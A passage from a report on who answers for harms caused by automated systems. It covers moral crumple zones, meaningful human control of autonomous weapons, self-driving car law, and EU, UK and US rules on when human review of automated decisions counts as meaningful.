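Even then, the people who designed, bought or authorised the model can answer for that choice. A manager who approves software that wrongly blocks one card in twenty knows that it will strand some customers, though not which ones. If the bank has nobody answering the phone at night, the manager can fairly be blamed for that. People likewise hold a driver who was too drunk to control the car responsible for hitting someone, because of the earlier decision to drink.

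Matthias anticipates part of this reply. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers, but Matthias calls that a different point, and holds that statistics about lifts in general guarantee nothing about one lift on one day. That is true, but we can judge whether someone took an unreasonable risk without such a guarantee. Matthias's argument works best where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did harm. Matthias accepts that when a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. A harmful action by a learning machine could be a similar accident. The main difference is that a company may have profited from taking the risk, which is a good reason to make it pay even if nobody deserves blame.

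A worse gap can appear when the people who understand a machine are not the ones who expect to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate what the weapon can do. Both groups may have acted in good faith.

### Approval and the moral crumple zone

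Requiring human approval puts a name on every file, but it may not close the gap, because the first premise applies to the approver too. An analyst with 30 seconds and a fraud score has little control over a wrong block and little knowledge of it. Matthias gives a weaker objection. He dismisses the idea of having an expert confirm a machine's diagnoses because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available, yet hospitals routinely use AI alongside experts.

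How much blame the analyst deserves depends on why they missed the mistake. If the customer's travel notice was on the screen and the analyst had ten minutes to review the case, ignoring it was careless. If the bank sends the analyst 600 cases a day and hides the notice three menus down, most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the job.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the danger that a person will be blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the system's reputation.

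One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

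Certification rules can also place the blame for a failure on the human operator. When ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Under the rules that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failure after that point is treated as the pilot's.

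Elish doesn't claim that these operators did nothing wrong, and three or four famous accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs. The pattern also isn't inevitable. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered nothing, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the case and had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

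### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver looking down until just before the impact.

The software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system also switched off the modified Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet Elish notes that within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges.

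Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family the same month. In March 2019 prosecutors said they found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that November that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

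She only partly fits Elish's description. She could have braked, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But lapses of attention are predictable in people who supervise automation, and Uber's managers had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. She was the only person convicted.

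### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", but the phrase is hard to define. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it by two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would have been different if the reasons or facts had been different. A good record isn't enough to show this. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new ones correctly, but it did so by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, fraud software that blocks cards mainly because they are used abroad could have a good record all winter and then fail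 every summer, when more customers travel.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. Both kinds of understanding are needed. The programmers in the earlier example understood the system but didn't feel responsible for its effects, and the commanders felt responsible without understanding the system. The condition is also meant to prevent harm, because someone who understands the system and expects to answer for it has a reason to act before anything goes wrong.

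Approval is not part of either condition. Suppose the bank's software flags foreign purchases, and an analyst approves each block after seeing only a score. Neither the software nor the analyst takes a customer's travel notice into account, so it doesn't affect the result. The analyst doesn't know what the score is based on. The developers do, but they assume that analysts will catch the mistakes. This arrangement is at level 5 but fails both conditions.

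Now suppose the software automatically blocks a card only when its owner reports it stolen, so it acts on the reason that matters. A named manager knows how the software works, including that somebody could make a false report, and accepts responsibility for the result. This automatic decision meets both conditions. The fighter jet's automatic pull-up plausibly does too, since it acts on the pilot's wish not to hit the ground, and its engineers understand when it will intervene.

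Designers can also meet the tracking condition by simplifying the system's surroundings. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

The account is less helpful about whose reasons count. It requires only that the reasons are human and relevant, and how well a system must respond to them depends on the context. The bank wants to prevent losses and the customer wants to pay for her hotel, so software could respond well to the bank's reasons and badly to hers. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the commander may still have full control of the weapon.

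### Weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A system that recommends targets leaves the attack to a person. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing the two, and classes Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli military has reportedly used to identify targets in Gaza, as recommendation systems.

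The distinction between an automatic decision and a recommendation that a human must approve matters less when the review is very short. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by the Lavender system, mainly to check that the target was male. The military denied that the system produced a list of people to attack and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the report is right, an officer could approve 180 names in an hour without learning whether any of them was a fighter.

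| System | Does it wait for a person? | Does it respond to the right reasons? | Does someone understand it and expect to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target list with 20 seconds per name | Yes | Only as far as the list does, since the reviewer has no time to check it | Doubtful; reviewers and developers may each rely on the other |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, far from other traffic | No | Mostly, because few other objects there behave like missiles | Yes, if the commander knows its limits and when to switch it off |
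| Drone that searches a town for fighters and attacks them | No | Doubtful; it must recognise civilians, surrender and disproportionate harm | Doubtful; its behaviour is hard to predict in a town |

The ship's gun meets both conditions better than the target list does, even though it has no approval step. With the list, even a hurried reviewer might notice that a building is a school and refuse the target. The drone removes that last chance to refuse, and it meets the two conditions no better than the list does.

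Some scholars would require a person to decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can be exercised in advance, but doubt that following procedures is enough to ensure it. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Making commanders formally responsible doesn't give them the understanding they need to make these judgments.

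The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every attack. It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand, which should make it easier to trace responsibility to a person. Senior officials must review new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, except for some systems, such as supervised ones that defend bases and ships.

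That policy may be changing. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). No new version appears to be public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a separate targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because the official was describing current practice, but the change anticipated in the doctrine would put the human on the loop, in this report's terms.

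International law already applies to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, but no treaty deals specifically with them. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did so in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and a month before the conference, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiating one.

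The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Such a rule would probably allow the ship's gun and prohibit the drone. It might not affect the target list, because a person formally approves each attack.

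### Cars

Driving law has gone further in assigning responsibility as automation increases. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the driving levels, divides the work between car and driver, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 attaches legal consequences to a similar division. The Act doesn't use the SAE levels, so the last column below shows only roughly how its rules would correspond to them once it is in force.

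| SAE driving level | Who drives | What the human must do | Who answers for the driving in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human, with help on steering and speed | Watch the road throughout | The driver |
| 3 | The system, in set conditions | Take over when the car asks | The company behind the system, until the time to take over runs out |
| 4 | The system, in set conditions | Nothing while the system is driving | The company behind the system, or a licensed operator if nobody in the car is in charge |
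| 5 | The system, everywhere | Nothing | As at level 4 |

Responsibility changes most between SAE levels 2 and 3, because at level 3 the human no longer has to watch the road. At level 2 the driver is responsible for the driving, but the manufacturer can share the blame for a crash. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had been reaching for a dropped phone.

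Under the British Act, the "user-in-charge" is a person who could take the controls while the car drives itself. They can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised system is in control. If the car runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The user must still be fit to drive and respond when the car asks them to take over. If they don't respond in the time allowed, they lose the immunity. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

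Compensation works separately. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays people injured by a car driving itself and can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove which line of code was at fault. Possibly nobody is guilty of careless driving in such a case, but executives can commit a crime if they hide safety information from the regulator. This is a practical answer to Matthias because the law sets in advance who pays and who must keep the system safe, and limits criminal blame to people who did something wrong.

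The immunity isn't available yet. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

The Act would probably not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, because it doesn't count a car as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it so as to intervene immediately, and that was her job. J3016 classifies a test car by what its designers intend the finished system to do, so a car can count as level 4 while a person still has to watch the road constantly.

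## How the law separates automated decisions from human ones

Responsibility under Britain's new driving law will depend on whether the person or the car was driving. Similarly, how the law treats decisions about loans, jobs and benefits often depends on whether a person took a real part in them. In the European Union, a decision can be unlawful if no person did, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

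### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all hold for the right to apply.

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only "decisions", a term the GDPR doesn't define and the CJEU interprets broadly. The decision must be "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things like someone's health, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR's examples of such decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

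If a bank's software refuses a business loan at level 7, all three conditions are met. If the software only decides which credit card to advertise to the customer, the third condition is probably not met. Many automatic decisions therefore fall outside Article 22 because their effects are too small.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition. A bank that automatically refuses a loan without a valid exception breaks the law even if the applicant never complains.

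There are three exceptions, which allow a company to decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An online lender might rely on the first, but automatic decisions can be convenient without being necessary. A bank that blocks cards might find the second more useful, because the GDPR's preamble says the law may authorise automatic decisions for fraud monitoring. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religious beliefs.

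Even under an exception, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The company must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

A company doesn't owe people these safeguards if a human takes a real part in the decision. This gives companies a reason to add an approver, so people's protection depends heavily on how much the approver has to do.

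### When a credit score is the decision

The *OQ* case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

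SCHUFA argued that its score was at most a recommendation. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. Treating the score as a decision was the harder step, since according to Verfassungsblog (2023) nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit.

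The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone counted as making the decision, only the lender would have had to explain its logic, and lenders generally don't know how the score works. SCHUFA does know, but would have had no duty to explain. Since the judgment, SCHUFA has needed one of the three exceptions. The German court had serious doubts that national law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

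The judgment doesn't give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another refuses 60 because its officers read payslips and phone employers. The same score could be a decision at the first bank and a recommendation at the second, and the company that produced it might not know how heavily each bank relies on it.

A high refusal rate shows how closely the outcome follows the score, which is what matters to an applicant who wants an explanation. It doesn't prove that officers follow the score blindly, since most of the refused applicants may be unable to afford the loan.

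### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Reuters reported that this would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR. The case began when a human rights association in France complained on behalf of 171 drivers there. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

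Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and their passenger ratings. It temporarily suspended some drivers it suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. The Dutch regulator found that low ratings also led to automatic deactivation, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently.

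According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The software detected a problem and closed the account without involving a person first. The effect was significant because a driver with no account can't earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

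Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it didn't permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. The company called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It has appealed. Hunton (2026) reports that, according to the authority, Uber has since changed its practices.

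The dispute about permanent deactivations is largely a factual one about whether a person assessed those drivers before Uber closed their accounts. Even if Uber wins that point, the finding about temporary suspensions could stand, because a review before permanent deactivation comes too late to make the earlier suspension a human decision.

Uber would do better to argue that a brief suspension isn't significant. A driver locked out for twenty minutes might lose one fare, but a week's suspension might leave them unable to pay the rent. The figure of 126 is of little help here because it covers one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

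The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4%. The appeal may overturn it. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were being challenged.

Article 22 may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which companies may decide automatically. The proposal would also clarify that they can do so even if a human could have made the decision, which would make the contract exception easier to use.

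### What counts as a real reviewer in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the law has generally permitted automated decisions with safeguards, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026). It previously prohibited them with exceptions, and still does for decisions that use sensitive data.

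The amended text, formally the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. If a solely automated decision is significant, the company has to give the person information about it, let them respond, arrange human intervention if they ask and let them contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, with Parliament's approval, so the test could change without a new Act.

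The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, expects a reviewer to assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, consider the relevant data, and have both the ability and the authority to change the result (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). It also expects the reviewer to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. The reviewer has to do this for every decision about a person, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Helping to design the system doesn't count as human involvement.

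The ICO wants an approval to pass the same timing, authority and judgment tests used for the bank's analyst. Under this standard, nominal approval at level 5 is legally the same as an automatic decision at level 7. The Dutch authority took a similar position in a 2025 draft on human intervention, which requires assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when necessary.

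The ICO separates human involvement, which happens during the decision, from human intervention, which is a review that the person affected can request afterwards. If an officer rereads an automatically refused loan application on appeal, that is intervention, and the original refusal still counts as automated.

The ICO's draft guidance is weak on cases where a person sets a rule and software applies it. Its example is a shop that decides which payment cards to accept. The shop's till makes no decision of its own when it rejects a card, so the safeguards don't apply. That is reasonable for a till, but it is less clear whether the safeguards apply to a lender that automatically refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income. Robodebt's averaging formula was also a simple rule that people had set in advance. If the exemption covered rules like these, people would lose the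 right to contest decisions determined by one wrong figure. The final guidance should limit the exemption to rules that don't assess anyone's circumstances.

The guidance is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026 and schedules the final version for winter 2026 in its list of forthcoming guidance, *Technology*. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account. It isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* (2026).

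### The rejected half of the pile

The ICO spoke with more than 30 employers about how they use these tools, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). Most believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose whom to advance. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concludes that in practice the software was often making the decision.

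One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but in practice reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

So two candidates for the same job, with the same manager and software, can receive legally different kinds of decision. Judging each decision separately is more precise than labelling the whole hiring process "human in the loop", but it is hard to enforce. A rejected candidate can't see how long the manager looked at her answers, and the employer may not have a record either. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human took part, which would help if the record included what the reviewer opened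 and when.

The ICO lets employers choose between giving every candidate a meaningful human decision and deciding automatically with the safeguards. A candidate whom the software rejects can demand that a person reconsider, but one whom a manager rejects after a brief but meaningful review has no such right under these provisions, and might have been better off with the software. A right to contest the decision in both cases would remove this disparity, but neither Article 22 nor its British replacement provides one.

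### California, Colorado and Italy

California's new privacy regulations, which businesses must comply with from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. *Reminder* (2026), by the law firm Taft, lists three requirements a reviewer must meet for the review to count as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. They must also analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

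The second requirement is the most demanding. A loan officer who knows what a score means and is free to ignore it still fails the test if they never open the rest of the file. The test covers what reviewers know, do and are allowed to do, but not how often they catch mistakes, so a business could satisfy it with reviewers who rarely catch one.

If the technology replaces a human in making a significant decision, such as one about a loan, home, job or medical treatment, the business must notify people beforehand, and they can ask for a plain explanation of how the system works. They can also opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human, so many businesses can choose whether people can reach a human at the start or only after a refusal.

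California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) separately bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review (2026), it makes California the first US state to require meaningful human oversight of certain employment decisions that involve AI.

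CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers have further duties if they rely primarily on the system. An analysis for the California Legislature, written before the bill's final passage, describes these duties in more detail. A human reviewer must investigate independently and gather supporting information, such as personnel files, samples of the person's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use the system's output against the worker if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer finds it misleading. The employer must also notify workers that the system was used in the decision, and workers can ask which of their data the system used.

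This rule comes closer than the others to what the experiments on approval support, because it directs the reviewer to evidence outside the system. However, the analysis also counts online customer reviews as possible evidence. If software flags a driver because passengers gave low ratings, a reviewer who reads the same passengers' comments learns why they were unhappy, but not whether their ratings were fair. The reviewer should at least look at trip records or ask the driver.

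An employer might also deny that it relied "primarily" on the system. A manager who reads a risk score and then spends five minutes looking for reasons to agree with it could say that the decision rested mainly on those reasons.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces an AI law that the state passed in 2024 and then delayed, applies more broadly. It covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, so a company can't avoid the law just by having a person sign. Someone who receives an adverse result can ask the company to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider, where this is commercially reasonable. The loan applicant could therefore ask for a review whether an officer or the software refused her, though a company that handles a million applications a year could argue that reviewing them isn't commercially reasonable.

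Italy's 2025 AI law reserves some decisions for people. Judges must decide how to interpret the law and weigh the evidence, and AI can support doctors but can't make medical decisions for them. This approach is simpler than checking whether a person properly reviewed each decision, and it suits decisions that a society wants a person to be responsible for. But it can't ensure that the judge or doctor does more than approve an AI's draft.

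| Law | What triggers it | What the reviewer must do | What the person affected can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision made solely by automated processing, which can include a score that a lender draws strongly on | The text sets no test; regulators look for authority and a real assessment | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
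| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Under the draft guidance, assess every case in time to change it, with training and authority | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
| California, privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Notice, an explanation, and usually either an opt-out or a human appeal |
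| California, No Robo Bosses Act | Use of an automated system to discipline or dismiss; most duties need primary reliance | Investigate independently and corroborate the output | Notice and information about their own data |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Reconsider an adverse result on request | Correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

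### Oversight when a human already decides

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, applies whether or not a decision is solely automated. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in recruitment, credit scoring and the management of workers. According to the National Law Review, a system can be high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision. If a loan officer carefully considers each recommendation, the bank may be outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still has to follow the AI Act's rules for the software.

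Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

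Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each output. A supervisor watching a system at level 7 could satisfy it if the controls and information were good enough for the risks involved. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities are sometimes exempt.

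Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a modest goal, since trained physicians still followed wrong advice from a chatbot. The duty to design for effective oversight is more useful because it makes the company that decides what the reviewer sees partly responsible for that oversight.

The EU has postponed most of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring. The list's entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud, so a bank may have to meet Article 14 when it decides on loans but not when it blocks a card for suspected fraud.

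### Rules that protect only against refusals

Some US states let software approve health insurance requests by itself but require a clinician to make any refusal, because a patient wrongly refused a scan may lose the chance of early treatment, while a wrongly approved scan costs the insurer money. Since January 2025, California has barred software from denying, delaying or reducing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional can decide that the care is unnecessary. In Arizona, an insurer's medical director must personally review a refusal on those grounds and use independent medical judgment.

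The arrangement saves clinicians' time for cases where they can protect someone. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a month, its software can safely approve 85,000 of them, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every request would take about 16,700 hours a month, while reviewing only the 15,000 that the software can't safely approve would take 2,500. Patients whose requests the software approves also get answers sooner.

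However, a doctor can sign a refusal without reviewing the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payments and didn't deny anyone treatment because it applied after patients had received care. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment addresses this kind of signing, provided that somebody checks how doctors do the reviews.

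Delay is another way around a one-way rule. Software that can't refuse a request can still leave it at the bottom of a queue, and a patient who gives up waiting has in effect been refused. California's law covers delay for this reason, though it would be hard to prove that the software made a particular request wait too long.

Some approvals can also cause harm. Unnecessary surgery can injure a patient, so an insurer might reasonably want a clinician to review some expensive or dangerous procedures before agreeing to pay. Approving fraudulent claims raises everyone's premiums.

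Still, leaving adverse decisions to a person would also work well outside medicine. Michigan's unemployment agency could have let its computer clear claimants and required a person with evidence to make every fraud accusation. Uber could let software reinstate drivers immediately but have a person decide on deactivations. The hiring managers in the ICO's case study did the opposite, focusing on the candidates who were doing well and leaving the rejections to the software.

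### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's errors and decide when to overrule it. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. As a result, Green argued, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the software then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

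Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that wrongly flags one claimant in ten. The agency might be afraid to buy it if it had to defend automatic decisions with that error rate. Once the agency promises that caseworkers will check every flag, the purchase looks safe, even if the caseworkers approve nearly all of them.

Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm.

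One reply to Green is that people do more in these systems than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. An officer who rarely catches a mistake might still explain a refusal to the applicant and pass on her complaint. But this also supports part of Green's case, because a law that requires "a human" without specifying a role can leave one badly placed person to perform all of them.

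The newer legal tests partly address the worry about legitimacy. When the ICO treats decisions that a manager merely clicks through as solely automated, the manager's presence no longer protects the employer. These tests work only if the regulator knows how the manager behaves, and the ICO learned this by talking to employers who volunteered.

The data protection rules handle blame better than Green's criticism might suggest. They place duties on the organisation, and the Dutch authority fined Uber, not a member of its staff. The rules don't stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer who approved the wrong case, but the risk of a fine gives the employer a financial reason to fix the conditions in which reviewers work.

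Green's proposal has limits too. It is meant for governments, and a bank has no obvious democratic body to approve its loan software. Review before launch can also miss problems that appear later, such as a reviewer becoming less attentive after a few months, so agencies would have to repeat the review.

His demand for evidence would fit well into the existing tests, none of which requires a company to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, a regulator could ask for the results of testing reviewers with planted errors. A bank whose loan officers refuse 34 of 40 wrong proposals would have good evidence that their review is meaningful, while a bank whose officers refuse five would struggle to explain what they add.

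## Whether higher autonomy calls for stricter controls

If a bank's loan officers refuse 34 of 40 planted errors, the bank gives up real protection when it lets the software decide alone. Many people conclude that systems which act by themselves need stricter controls than systems which wait for a person. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person must approve an action, the approval is a barrier between the system's error and the harm it would cause.
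2. Automatic action removes that barrier.
3. The level of risk that people should accept stays the same.
4. Therefore the other barriers must be stronger.

Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing loans to 100 of every 10,000 applicants, and officers stop 85 of those refusals. The other 15 applicants are wrongly refused loans. If the bank removes the officers, all 100 are. To get back to 15, the bank has to make the software more accurate or add other checks that stop 85% of its mistakes.

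If the officers stopped only 13.6% of the mistakes, the same share as Anthropic's paid testers, about 86 wrong refusals were already getting through, and a weak replacement would be enough to keep that number from rising. The argument therefore depends on what share of mistakes the officers stopped, and a bank that never measured this doesn't know how strong the replacement has to be.

Even a careless reviewer limits how many decisions a system can make. An officer who handles 60 applications a day can pass on at most 60 mistakes a day, while software that decides 6,000 can make 100 times as many at the same error rate. Robodebt's averaging rule did so much damage partly because staff time no longer limited its use. But an automatic system sometimes makes fewer mistakes because it can wait for better evidence before acting, as the fighter jet's automatic pull-up does.

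The premise about acceptable risk is the weakest. If the bank keeps its error rate at 15 in 10,000 but handles ten times as many applications, each applicant faces the same risk, yet ten times as many people lose loans by mistake. A regulator concerned with the total would want a lower rate. People may also reasonably accept more risk in return for a benefit. Someone with diabetes might tolerate an occasional wrong adjustment from an insulin pump because the pump lets them sleep through the night. The loan applicant has no such reason, since the bank keeps most of the savings.

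An organisation that removes a reviewer should replace whatever protection the reviewer gave and limit how far a single mistake can spread. This doesn't mean that every automatic system needs stricter controls than every system with an approver.

### Testing software by how much it controls

Safety engineers have built versions of this argument into their standards. An unusually explicit one appears in *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for finding and reducing hazards in military systems. Engineers normally rate a hazard by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. According to the standard, this doesn't work for software, because most software is written for one application and has no useful record of past failures. The standard therefore replaces likelihood with a "software control category", which measures how much control the software has over dangerous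 equipment.

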